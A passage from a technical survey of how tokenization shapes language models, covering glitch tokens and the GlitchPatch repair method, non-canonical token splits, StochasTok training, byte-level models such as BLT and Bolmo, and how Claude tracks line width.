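| Fails to repeat or spell it | Llama 3.1 | 16,579 | 12.9% |
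| Fails to repeat, spell or measure it | Llama 3.1 | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Even counting only failures to repeat a token, Tang and colleagues found about twenty times as many glitch tokens as Land and Bartolo. Land and Bartolo's prompts gave the model many chances to produce the token, whereas Tang and colleagues required an exact match in a single reply. Land and Bartolo noticed that chat models often drop a leading space when they copy a string, which an exact-match test would count as a failure. Some of the 11,733 tokens may therefore be harmless.

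Models have to learn the letters of their tokens indirectly, so a model can fail the spelling and length tasks even when it knows what a token means. Tang and colleagues reply that models gave the right length for at least 80% of their vocabularies, which suggests that the failures depend on the particular token and not on a general inability to count. Even so, a token whose spelling the model has not learned may not be under-trained in any other respect. The researchers also tested samples of 2,000 glitch tokens in five of the models on three practical tasks: answering questions, copying text and completing names in computer code. The models made no mistakes in any of the three tasks for almost 30% of these tokens.

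In the broad sense, "glitch token" describes a symptom, and under-training is one cause of it. The 0.4% figure is closer to the share of tokens that the model has barely learned.

### Feeding the same text as other tokens

If a single embedding causes the fault, the model should do better when the same string is encoded as different tokens. A change to ChatGPT seems to have tested this by chance. Around 14 February 2023, ChatGPT suddenly became able to repeat the known glitch tokens, and many people assumed that OpenAI had patched it. Watkins later concluded that OpenAI had probably switched it to a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens, which splits " petertodd" into three pieces. The model may have changed at the same time, so the new tokenizer may not explain the improvement.

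GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens. This repaired 37% of them in the smaller Llama model and 41% in Qwen3.8, but it also caused 9.7% and 6.5% of normal tokens to fail, respectively. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the fragment "rastructure", so removing the faulty fragment also split the normal word into smaller pieces.

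The final method leaves the merge rules alone and swaps tokens after the tokenizer has done its work. For each glitch token, a program looks for sequences of normal tokens that decode to the same text. If *E* is encoding, *D* decoding and *R* the replacement, then for every text *x*

*D*(*R*(*E*(*x*))) = *D*(*E*(*x*)).

The program ranks the candidate sequences with a quick estimate and tries up to eight of them on twelve test questions. It then scores each candidate by

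*U* = *N*_fix/12 − 2*N*_reg/*m*₊ − 0.02Δ/8,

where *N*_fix is the number of questions that the model failed with the original token and now passes, *N*_reg the number it passed and now fails, *m*₊ the number it passed originally, and Δ the number of extra tokens.

Suppose the model passed two questions with the original token. A candidate that adds two tokens and fixes nine failures without breaking either success scores 0.75 − 0.005 = 0.745. If it also breaks one of those successes, it loses a whole point and drops below zero, so the program rejects it. The winning sequence must pass further tests before it enters a table of replacements. In use, the software only looks up replacements in this table.

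GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.1% of the glitch tokens across the ten models, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. The share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. Normal tokens do not change, because the table does not contain them. Three rival methods that intervene inside the model repaired between 25% and 71%.

Tang and colleagues report that the token "fortawesome" led a model to describe a game about building forts. When they added a space to make it "fort awesome", the model correctly described a library of icons. Adding the space comes close to the substitution test for an interface artifact, since it changes the units but not the content or the model. GlitchPatch obtains the relevant answer without changing the text.

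The practical benefit is smaller than one might infer from the 85% figure. The final evaluation uses the same three kinds of task as the search but words them differently. In the practical tasks, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so wrong answers were still fairly common.

Splitting glitch tokens into single characters or bytes also fell short, repairing at most 54% of them in the three models where the researchers tried it. If hidden letters were the whole problem, splitting should have worked very well, at least for spelling and length. Models evidently also need pieces that often appeared next to each other in training.

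The researchers report that 3,681 of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens remain unrepaired. About 5% of the model's glitch tokens (1,473) are single bytes or other short units that no sequence of normal tokens can replace. Another 6% or so have possible replacements, but none passed the tests. The last 2% received a replacement and still failed the final evaluation. Tokens with many possible replacements were the easiest to repair, with a success rate of 98.7% for those with more than fifty and 85.4% for those with one to three.

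### Cases at the edge

Glitch tokens persisted after GPT-3. Willison notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read this string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string is a single token and probably comes from the username of davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in the Reddit counting forum. An under-trained embedding is a plausible cause. The letters of "JDL" all occur in the string, though in a different order, so the embedding may have retained some information about its spelling. Such errors suggest that embeddings can be under-trained to different degrees.

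*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes similar behaviour in two Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistook " Nameeee" for the marker that ends its written reasoning, broke off and became confused. It often misread "EDMFunc" as words beginning with H or as Japanese names. The models usually kept the "Full" in "FullEDMFunc", a separate token, and replaced only the rest. Willison (2025), in a note on the paper, gives the simplest test for such tokens, which is to tell the model to repeat a string and nothing else, though the test does not show why a model fails.

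Researchers can inspect a model's embeddings directly only if its developer publishes them. For GPT-4, Land and Bartolo took suspect tokens from open models that share its tokenizer and prompted GPT-4 with them. They also found under-trained tokens in the larger vocabulary of GPT-4o, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Lennart Finke's 2025 post on gpt-oss, OpenAI's models with published weights, investigates what can be learned from them about the company's training data. Tang and colleagues cite the post as evidence that the problem persists in GPT-5. For GPT-6, they cite a user's report that ChatGPT repeated a token endlessly. This is much weaker evidence, because a model can get stuck in a loop for many reasons.

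The seahorse emoji is a different case. In 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT would claim that this emoji existed, produce a fish or a horse, correct itself and try again, sometimes many times. Unicode had no seahorse emoji, so there was no token for it that could have been under-trained. The model was wrong about the emoji existing, and its vocabulary contained only similar ones. It could often identify the emoji it had just written as wrong, whereas older models could not identify their misreadings of glitch tokens.

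Tang and colleagues also list Claude Opus 5 among the models with glitch tokens, citing the July 2026 forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*. The post reports that the words "see the below", followed by a dash, led Claude to write what looked like a message from another user. When asked about it, Claude attributed the text to the person it was talking to. Asking it to see "the math proof below" produced a proof.

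These are common words, and a dash is a common character, so an under-trained token is an unlikely explanation. The post's author first suspected a leak of other people's prompts, but came to think that Claude was completing an unfinished message, as a model does before developers train it to act as an assistant. The invented messages often contained Claude's stylistic habits, which fits this view and which a leak would not explain.

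The effect was sensitive to details. One user could not reproduce it until someone suggested a different kind of dash, and then saw it in about 70% of attempts. Others failed even after thirty tries. Changing the characters slightly can alter the tokens, but it can also make the prompt look more or less like the start of a document. The example is better described as confusion about who is speaking than as a glitch token.

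### Do models notice an unknown token?

A person who sees a letter from an unfamiliar script usually knows at once that it is unfamiliar, and can still copy its shape and tell it apart from another unknown letter. Models can do something comparable with unknown words, because these consist of familiar tokens. GPT-J, for example, copied all the nonsense strings, but an unknown token has no visible shape for a model to copy.

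When asked to repeat a glitch token, GPT-3 often replied that it did not understand or could not hear the speaker. At other times it replied with an insult or confidently repeated something else, and trivial changes in the wording of the request could change the type of reply. Its statements that it could not understand or hear are therefore poor evidence that it recognised the token as unknown.

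Land and Bartolo's copying test provides clearer evidence that models can fail to notice their mistakes. They asked models to rearrange a list of passwords and told them never to change an item, however strange it looked. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the glitch tokens wrong and then could not tell the original from their faulty copy. To find such a mistake, a model has to compare its copy with the original, which it cannot read.

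A model may have the information it needs to recognise an unknown token. Land and Bartolo can often detect an under-trained token from the length of its embedding alone, so a model's layers could in principle do the same. Ordinary training does little to teach this, however, because a token that never appears in the training text provides no examples of the right response. The model would have to generalise from tokens that are merely rare, or developers would have to add unused tokens to its training text, along with replies saying that the token is unfamiliar.

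People can also miss gaps in what they perceive. Hardly anyone notices in daily life that each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. Readers easily notice an unfamiliar letter because they can see its shape even when they cannot identify it, but an under-trained embedding may give the model too little information to recognise that something is missing.

It is unclear whether current models detect unknown tokens more often. The repetition task in GlitchPatch counts "I don't recognise this string" as a failure, the same as a wrong word. A better test would score such responses separately and include ordinary tokens, to check that the model does not respond this way to any string that looks odd.

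## What changes when the units of input change

CharBench compares different words, and words that are tokenized differently usually also differ in length and familiarity. A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes only the units the model receives. Researchers have split text differently for already trained models, varied the splits during training, and built models that read bytes instead of subword tokens.

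### The same text in other tokens

A tokenizer produces only the canonical split, but a model accepts any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary. (GlitchPatch relies on this to avoid faulty tokens.) A word of *n* letters has up to

2ⁿ⁻¹

splits, because each gap between two letters may or may not be a boundary. For "strawberry" the maximum is 512, although a split is possible only if the vocabulary contains every piece. Training text normally reaches a model in canonical splits alone, so one might expect it to make little sense of the others.

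In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 standard tests to three instruction-following models with seven or eight billion parameters. They either broke the canonical tokens at random into smaller ones or split the whole text into single characters.

| Share of the original score retained | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87.7% | 79.4% |
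| OLMo 2 | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages make the weakest model look better than it is. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when its input was split into single characters. It kept over 40% of its original score, but random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right. Qwen 2.5 lost only 3.6 points on the same questions, so at least some models can read text letter by letter without being trained to.

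Zheng and colleagues then looked for tasks in which a different split might help, and found four for Llama 3.1.

| Task | Alternative split | Canonical score | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the most common letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Invent a phrase for an acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of some code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
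| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Three digits, from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The arithmetic result confirms what Singh and Strouse found with commas, this time without any added characters. The counting result is just as useful because it also leaves the text unchanged. Zhang, Cao and You had to insert separators to keep letters apart, and those may have affected the model in other ways. Every word in the test was a single token in Llama's vocabulary, which hides the letters completely. Yet separating the letters removed only about a fifth of the errors, lowering the error rate from 33.5% to 26.5%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the unfamiliar format, so hidden letters could account for more than a fifth. But the model still miscounted letters in many words when it received them one by one.

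It is less clear why single-character input helps with code, since the question is what the code does. On CUTE, a benchmark of exercises with letters and words, single-character input made all three models worse, and Llama 3.1 dropped from 68.0% to 52.7%. Some CUTE tasks deal with whole words, and these may be harder when the words are split up. Access to letters evidently helps with some spelling tasks and hinders others.

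### Correct words that look misspelled

Models not trained to follow instructions respond very differently to unusual splits. When Zheng and colleagues gave such a model a recipe request split into single characters, its reply began "I aam glade tio hear". The reply was on topic, so the model had extracted some of the request's meaning, but it soon degenerated into repetition.

The ability to answer fluently appeared in the first stage of instruction training, which uses example requests and answers. It depended on a clear marker between the request and the answer. Without one, the share of common English words in a small Llama model's answers fell from 79% to 7%.

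Zheng and colleagues suspect that models treat oddly split words as misspelled. If so, a model that only continues text will imitate the supposed mistakes, while one trained to answer requests will still write well, because it has learned to do so even when users spell badly. To test this, they asked the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 to repeat oddly split words, and it got 92.0% right. They also showed it a real misspelling in canonical tokens next to the correct word in an unusual split, and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The version without instruction training scored 90.8% on the first test and 48.2% on the second.

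This is a reasonable mistake, because real typos also tend to break a word into smaller tokens. Llama seems to rely on this cue more than on the letters, although all the letters are in its input. The experiment covers only one family of models, but there, separating the letters was not enough for the model to check a spelling.

### Unusual splits in other languages

English may be an unusually easy case, because models are trained on so much of it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment with six kinds of test in 27 languages.

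| Average loss, relative to the canonical score | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's loss from random splits is almost twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues measured in English, though the tests differed. The loss tended to be larger in languages where the tokenizer normally uses more tokens per word. Ghosh and Jyothi could not separate this from those languages' other disadvantages, such as having less training text.

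Random splits usually make the input longer, which could itself hurt performance. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated one test using only splits within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so unfamiliar boundaries are a problem even when the number of tokens hardly changes. The loss was somewhat smaller in larger models. On mathematical word problems, it fell from 21.1% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 16.2% in the 14-billion-parameter version.

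The two studies differ on which type of answer gets worse the most. Zheng and colleagues found that models did better when they wrote a free answer than when they picked an option, perhaps because a model writes in canonical tokens and soon has familiar text to build on. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses for free answers, so this explanation may not apply generally.

The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Tamil, Bengali and Armenian, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, leaving few alternative splits to try. Text in these languages is therefore normally split in a way that would be an unusual experiment in English.

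### Do models mistake a new split for a new word?

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue that models treat two splits of the same word as different words. They put brackets around some words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes wrote the original word again in different tokens, such as un|bel|ievable instead of a single token for "unbelievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call this a "phantom edit". On their account, the model treats the word as replaced because the token numbers have changed.

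Many of these cases may have a simpler explanation. In the one model the researchers analysed in detail, a Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced one token with one other, mainly swapping the versions of a word with and without a leading space. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space before it. If the model leaves out the brackets when it copies the sentence, the same word follows a space and becomes a different token, even though the model has failed to replace the word. About 20% of phantom edits used more tokens than the original, as in un|bel|ievable, and missing brackets explain these less well.

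Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits. The share of phantom edits dropped to between 0% and 5%, and the models replaced more words. But a model that cannot write the old word has to write something else, so this does not show that it had confused a new split with a new word. Llama 3.1 could repeat more than 90% of oddly split words, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally fail to connect different splits.

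### Varied splits during training

If models struggle because they have learned from only one split per word, developers could vary the splits during training. StochasTok, a method by Sims and colleagues, does this without changing the vocabulary. After tokenizing the text as usual, a program picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same text, if the vocabulary contains such a pair. By default it makes one attempt for every ten tokens. In the toy vocabulary, low|est might become lo|w|est in one place and low|es|t in another. This gives the model evidence about what its tokens contain, which ordinary text provides only indirectly, through things like typos.

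Sims and colleagues trained one small model (50 million parameters) in this way and another on canonical splits. They then trained both further on six kinds of question, such as which of four words has the most n's, which ends in "ad" and which is the longest. They used only canonical tokens for this further training and the test. The StochasTok model quickly became almost perfect, but the ordinary model never reached high accuracy. The two did about equally well on standard tests of language understanding.

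Both models received the same tokens in the test, so the format of the test questions cannot explain the difference. The ordinary model had not learned enough about how its tokens are spelled. In the other model's practice questions, the letters to look for made up at most half of the correct word, but the model also succeeded when they made up more than half, so it had not merely memorised answers.

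The method can also fix a model that has already been trained. A model of the same size that had trained for 30,000 steps on canonical splits needed only 2,000 more steps with StochasTok before it could learn the questions almost perfectly. GPT-2 improved considerably after 7,000 extra steps with StochasTok, while the same number with canonical splits had no effect.

Addition gave a similar result. Small models trained on ordinary tokens learned to add long numbers slowly, apparently one example at a time. A model trained with StochasTok soon added almost perfectly, even on questions split into single digits or in other ways it had not trained on. But a model trained on single characters solved the problems only when they were split into single characters.

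All of these models are tiny by current standards, and Sims and colleagues worked only in English. Large models already spell most of their tokens correctly, so they may have less to gain. Ghosh and Jyothi used a related method to train Qwen3 on 1,116 English science questions, each in up to 30 versions, most of them with different splits. Average accuracy on canonical input rose from 78.3% to 81.8%, but it rose almost as far, to 81.2%, when they instead trained the model on each question repeated 30 times in its canonical split. The relative loss from random splits was 8.5% before training on the varied splits and 8.6% after. The model mostly got better at the questions and hardly any more tolerant of unusual splits, although Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenization.

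### How byte-level models work

A byte-level model receives "strawberry" as ten units, one for each letter, so the two r's in "berry" are separate inputs. But English text has roughly four times as many bytes as tokens, so running every layer on every byte takes much more computation than running them on tokens.

Most recent designs reduce this computation by pooling neighbouring bytes into groups called patches. A few small layers combine the bytes in each patch into one list of numbers. The large middle part of the model, which does most of the computation, processes only the patches. Another set of small layers then turns the results back into bytes. A patch may be as long as a subword token, but the model computes its numbers from the bytes instead of looking them up in a table, so the numbers can carry information about the letters.

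The designs differ mainly in how they choose the patches. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) of Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, uses a separate small model to estimate how hard each byte is to predict. If *p*(*v*) is the probability that the next byte is *v*, the uncertainty is the entropy

*H* = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*).

Two equally likely bytes give an entropy of 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A new patch begins wherever the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold. In a sentence that mentions "George R.R. Martin", the G and the e after it are both hard to predict, so each starts a new patch. The rest of the name is easy to predict after "Ge", so the G is a patch of its own and the next patch runs from the e to the end of the name. BLT therefore uses most of its computation where the text is least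 predictable.

H-Net, another byte-level design, learns where to place the boundaries while it learns to predict text. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, note that it does so by comparing the representation of each byte with that of the byte before. Their own model, Bolmo, compares each byte with the next one instead:

*b*ₜ = ½ (1 − cos(*q*ₜ₊₁, *k*ₜ)),

where *k*ₜ and *q*ₜ₊₁ are lists of numbers computed from the current byte and the next. The score *b*ₜ is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions, and a high score ends the patch. Looking ahead lets Bolmo end a patch after "flower" in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers". Subword tokenizers also take later letters into account, and Bolmo learns to copy their boundaries with over 99% accuracy.

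Copying the tokenizer makes sense because Bolmo is a conversion of a subword model, Olmo 3, with seven billion parameters. Minixhofer and colleagues first froze Olmo 3's large layers and trained only the new byte-reading and byte-writing parts to imitate the original. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1% of what such a model usually needs. Most of Bolmo therefore still works on the chunks that Olmo 3's tokenizer would produce, and it also adds the embedding of an old subword token to each byte. The main change is that Bolmo can access the letters when it reads and writes.

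Pooling removes much of the extra computation that bytes require. BLT matches Llama 3 when both are trained with the same amount of computation, and it can run with half as much computation as Llama 3, with slightly worse results. Bolmo writes about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for the subword model, according to *Introducing Bolmo* (2025), an announcement by Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo. Bolmo's average score in mathematics is 48.9, well below Olmo 3's 55.3. But Olmo 3's score fell to 49.8 when Minixhofer and colleagues trained it further on the same data, so the switch to bytes can explain only a small part of the decline.

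Bytes can also help beyond letter tasks. When Pagnoni and colleagues dropped letters, repeated them or changed their case, BLT was about 8 points more accurate than a subword model trained on the same data. It also translated better from several languages that Llama's tokenizer handles poorly, scoring 12.7 against 4.7 for Bengali into English, and did better at the transcription task from PhonologyBench.

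### Bolmo on the CUTE test

CUTE contains the kind of task that byte-level models should do best. A model has to spell words, swap the h and the a in "that" to make "taht", or add a z after every n in "not" to make "nzot". In other items, it has to perform the same operations on the words of a sentence, or choose which of two words is closer to a third in spelling or meaning.

Pagnoni and colleagues found that BLT scored more than 25 points higher than two Llama 3 models, one of which had trained on about 16 times as much data. BLT got 99.9% on the spelling tasks. But Minixhofer and colleagues found that BLT and two other byte-level models all did worse than Olmo 3, a stronger subword model. Without this second comparison, the first would be strong evidence that tokens are the main obstacle. The table also gives results for EXECUTE, a multilingual version of CUTE.

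| Model | Units | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaByte | Bytes | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| BLT | Bytes | 52.3 | 46.3 |
| TFree-Hat | Bytes | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 | Subwords | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3 after further training | Subwords | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Bolmo | Bytes | 78.6 | 71.6 |

Bolmo, which reads bytes, scores 21.7 points higher than the original Olmo 3, but the change of units accounts for at most 5.7 of those points, or about a quarter. Bolmo's training data included exercises in spelling, reversing words, and swapping, deleting and replacing letters. When Minixhofer and colleagues gave Olmo 3 further training on this data without changing its tokenizer, it improved by 16.0 points. On EXECUTE, the change of units accounts for 2.4 of 16.5 points.

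Minixhofer and colleagues attribute the surprisingly good score of the original Olmo 3 to scale. They suggest that how well a model learns about characters depends mainly on how much it is trained and how many parameters it has. A byte-level model should need less of both, but Olmo 3 had probably trained on far more text than the earlier byte-level models. On this account, the exercises let a model learn about characters with less training. They made up only about 0.04% of the data, but without them the converted models did not learn to handle letters during their short training, even though every letter was in their input.

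However, the exercises closely resemble the test. The researchers generated them with CUTE's own software, though from a list of 150,000 words that excluded the test words. Some of the 16-point gain may therefore reflect practice with this type of question rather than a broader understanding of spelling. The exercises were only in English, so the improvement on EXECUTE suggests that the skill carries over to other languages to some extent, but EXECUTE uses similar tasks.

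CUTE scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1, which scored 68.0, far above what Pagnoni and colleagues' results imply for a version without instruction training. Instruction training or the wording of the questions can therefore matter as much as the units of input.

At one billion parameters, some byte-level models again score higher on CUTE than the subword model, and others score lower. OLMo 2, the subword model, scored 27.5. Two versions of H-Net scored 17.4 and 24.2, and BLT scored 37.6, although this BLT has about 4.5 billion parameters including its large embedding tables. Bolmo scored 60.0, but its training included the exercises and OLMo 2's did not.

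The work appeared in *Nature* in October 2026. In LMU Munich's article about the paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper's last author, Valentin Hofmann, says that subword models struggle with tasks such as spelling a word backwards, and that the converted models do much better. The comparison with the retrained Olmo 3 suggests that a subword model could have closed most of this gap with further training.

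### Which layers process the letters

Edman and Fraser, two of the creators of CUTE, ask why byte-level models still make so many mistakes with letters. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), they blame the pooling into patches. They trained small models from scratch on the same text, letting some layers process every byte and others only one position per word. All models then received CUTE exercises, either alone or as 1% of a larger amount of ordinary text. These are the results for models with 24 layers, or about 400 million parameters:

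| Model | CUTE, exercises alone | CUTE, exercises mixed with text | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer processes bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.0 |
| 18 word layers, interleaved with byte layers | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.0 |
| 18 word layers in one block, as in BLT and Bolmo | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Subword tokens | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.2 |

The subword model had the same exercises as the model that processes bytes in every layer, but scored less than half as much when it trained on them alone. The units clearly matter far more here than in the comparison between Bolmo and the retrained Olmo 3. A likely reason is that Olmo 3 had already learned from trillions of tokens, enough to pick up much of their spelling, while these models had seen only four billion words. Bytes may mainly reduce the training a model needs before it can work with letters.

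Having the letters in the input was not enough, though. When the exercises were mixed with other text, the model that most resembles BLT and Bolmo did worse than the subword model. A smaller model with 12 layers, ten of which processed only words, scored close to zero even after training on the exercises alone.

Edman and Fraser changed those ten layers one part at a time. Letting the attention mechanism work on every byte raised the score to 64.0, but doing the same for the feedforward parts raised it only to 1.4. Attention moves information between positions, and a model must copy individual letters from one position to another to reverse a word or delete a letter. A model that pools letters early may have too few layers that can do this.

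Edman and Fraser also mention Amharic, which ordinary subword models process almost entirely as bytes because their tokenizers typically contain no merges for its script. These models can score close to 100% on EXECUTE in Amharic after a few examples, although they were trained on hardly any Amharic text. They do much worse on these tasks in languages that make up far more of their training text. This supports the idea that large tokens hide letters most in the languages that the tokenizer compresses best.

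Processing bytes throughout a model takes more time and memory. The subword model in the table trained about three times as fast, ran 3.6 times as fast and needed half as much memory for training. It had no clear disadvantage outside letter tasks. Its speed and lower memory use help explain why developers have kept subword tokens, since most users seldom need a model to rearrange letters.

### Text as an image

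Developers can also drop characters and give a model a picture of the text. Software renders the page and divides it into small squares of pixels, which replace tokens. The model then receives the shapes of the letters, as a human reader does, so the misspelling "strawbery" looks almost the same as the correct word instead of becoming an unrelated sequence of numbers. Minixhofer and colleagues include DeepSeek-OCR, a 2025 system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among examples of this approach.

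A picture of text can lose information that a tokenizer preserves. The Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а are different characters with different bytes, but they usually look identical in print. In a picture they become metamers, which no model could tell apart by shape. This loss is sometimes welcome, because a reader who wants to know what a text says rarely cares which alphabet a look-alike letter comes from. If the image is too coarse, ordinary letters may also blur together.

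One square may cover several letters, and the model converts each square into a single list of numbers, much as BLT does with the bytes in a patch. Whether such a model can count the r's in "strawberry" should therefore depend on how well its later layers can separate the letters and how much training it has had on such tasks.

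## Whether models perceive text in an unhuman way

A byte-level model and a subword model can process the same sentence in different units and interpret it about equally well. Yet people disagree about what it means that most models never receive the letters. Some think tokens cut models off from text in a way that has no human counterpart. Others regard models' failures with letters as a formatting problem, or doubt that tokens cause most of them. "Perceive" here does not imply experience.

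### Letters recalled and letters seen

Long (2025), in *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, a post on LessWrong, traces several well-known failures to a single cause: the model cannot see what people are asking it about. A reader who wants to count the r's in "strawberry" can look at each letter. GPT-4o receives the word, with the space before it, as the number 101830, and Long wishes it good luck finding the r's in that. Written out in full, the argument runs:

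1. A language model receives text only as tokens.
2. A token shows the model no parts.
3. So a model that answers correctly about the letters in a token has recalled a fact about the token and has not observed the letters.
4. A reader observes the letters.
5. So a model's contact with text differs in kind from a reader's.

Long's argument goes no further than the claim about recall. A LessWrong commenter discussing glitch tokens writes that a person can break an unfamiliar written symbol down into lines, shapes and dots, whereas for a language model tokens are "essentially atomic qualia". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The argument requires only that tokens be atomic for the model, not that the model have qualia.

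Models receive text only as tokens, but tokens are not always larger than letters. Amharic text reaches most models nearly byte by byte, and a typo can break an English word into single characters. The argument therefore applies to common words in the languages that a tokenizer compresses well.

A token's number doesn't show its letters, but the model's layers process the token's embedding, and simple probes can often read the first letter from that. The embedding also has ample room for the other letters: ten letters from an alphabet of 26 take 10 × log₂ 26 ≈ 47 bits, and an embedding has thousands of numbers. Long reasons similarly about pictures. A square of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours contains 14 × 14 × 3 × 8 = 4,704 bits, and one of Meta's vision models turns it into 4,096 numbers, which could hold all of them. Long had planned to argue that this conversion discards the pixels,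 but came to think that models might have trouble with pictures because training seldom rewards attention to fine detail. Their trouble with letters may have the same cause.

A defender of the argument can reply that the model gets these letters from training, not from the page. If somebody secretly changed the tokenizer's table so that 101830 stood for "blueberry" instead of "strawberry", a reader would notice the new word at once, but the model would go on answering questions about strawberries. This difference is real, but in ordinary use the table never changes, and any change to a word's letters changes its tokens, so what the model receives depends on the spelling. The model lacks a general way to work out a word's spelling from its tokens. A reader learns a few dozen letter shapes and can then take any word apart, while a model has to learn the letters in each of a hundred thousand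 tokens more or less separately.

Long first wrote that a model could answer the strawberry question only by having memorised that the token has three r's, but later withdrew this as too strong, since a model might instead have memorised the token's spelling and work from that. As evidence that a model may not know even the spelling, Long reports that ChatGPT could not reverse "riedenheit", a fragment that is a single token in its vocabulary. Someone replied with a prompt that got the older GPT-3.5 to reverse it by inventing words that contain the fragment, spelling them, numbering the letters and reading the list backwards. But GPT-3.5 uses a smaller vocabulary, in which the fragment may well be several tokens, so this result is weaker evidence against Long's claim than it seems.

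How much a model's recall of letters differs from a person's situation depends on the person. A commenter on Long's post points out that someone who hears the word "strawberry" cannot see its letters either, but can spell it from memory and count them. Speech sounds are a closer parallel, because a person can lack all access to the individual sounds in a word. Most of the Portuguese non-readers could not remove the first sound from a word they had just heard. Fluent readers also overlook printed letters in very common words.

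Readers can look again, however. In the same discussion, one person described most human perception as "kind of tokenized", but said people can look more closely when they need to, and suggested giving models a tool that returns a word as separate letters. Long doubted that this would be the same, because people do not run a program to see letters. Another participant objected that many features, such as whether two words rhyme well enough for a poem, cannot be found by zooming in on a single piece. For letters, at least, the tool would make models more like human readers. A model would still have to detect when it needs to look again, which a reader does almost without effort.

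The same argument applies below the level of letters. Long notes that a model that receives single characters would still have trouble counting the pen strokes in the Chinese character 罐. Every system of units leaves out whatever is smaller than the units. If that were enough to make a model's contact with text different in kind, character-level models would be just as alien to a Chinese reader.

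Models might differ in kind from human readers for reasons unrelated to tokens. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, starts with the observation that brain damage can destroy a person's ability to read but spare the ability to write, or the reverse. A language model takes in and produces text through the same stack of layers. Saldaña Ulloa found that output scores could not validly test whether comprehension and production fail together in models, because both scores come from the same next-token probabilities. For example, if the right word is the most probable, the model necessarily ranks it above any wrong alternative. Saldaña Ulloa places models at a distinct point in "the space of possible minds", but offers this as an interpretation of the results, not something they prove. A byte-level model with a single stack of layers would belong at much the same point.

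### How Claude keeps track of line width

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the line breaks in such text, a model has to know how many characters the current line already contains, but the tokens don't include this count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude assigned high probability to the correct line breaks at every width.

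Let *k* be the width, *c* the number of characters in the line so far and *w* the number that the next word needs. The line should break if

*k* − *c* < *w*.

In the main example, lines are about 50 characters wide, and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take up ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so it doesn't fit.

Claude estimates *c* in its first two layers. Several attention heads attend to the last line break. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens since the break by four, the average number of characters in a token, and then adjust the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. They can do this because a token's embedding reflects how many characters it has. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the two layers account for 97%.

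Claude represents a line's character count as a position on a twisting curve rather than as a single number that grows with each character. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging Claude's internal numbers for every count from 1 to 150. Almost all of it fits into six dimensions. (Mathematicians call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold.) Ten features mark stretches of the curve. One is active when a line has between 35 and 55 characters, the next between 45 and 65, and the stretches get wider as the count rises. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in a mouse's brain that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

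Because the curve twists through several dimensions, neighbouring counts can stay distinguishable while all the values remain moderate. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together until the model could not distinguish 41 from 42, or stretch out to enormous values. One attention head rotates the curve for *c* so that each count lines up with a width slightly above it, and the head therefore responds most strongly when the line of text is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of *k* − *c*.

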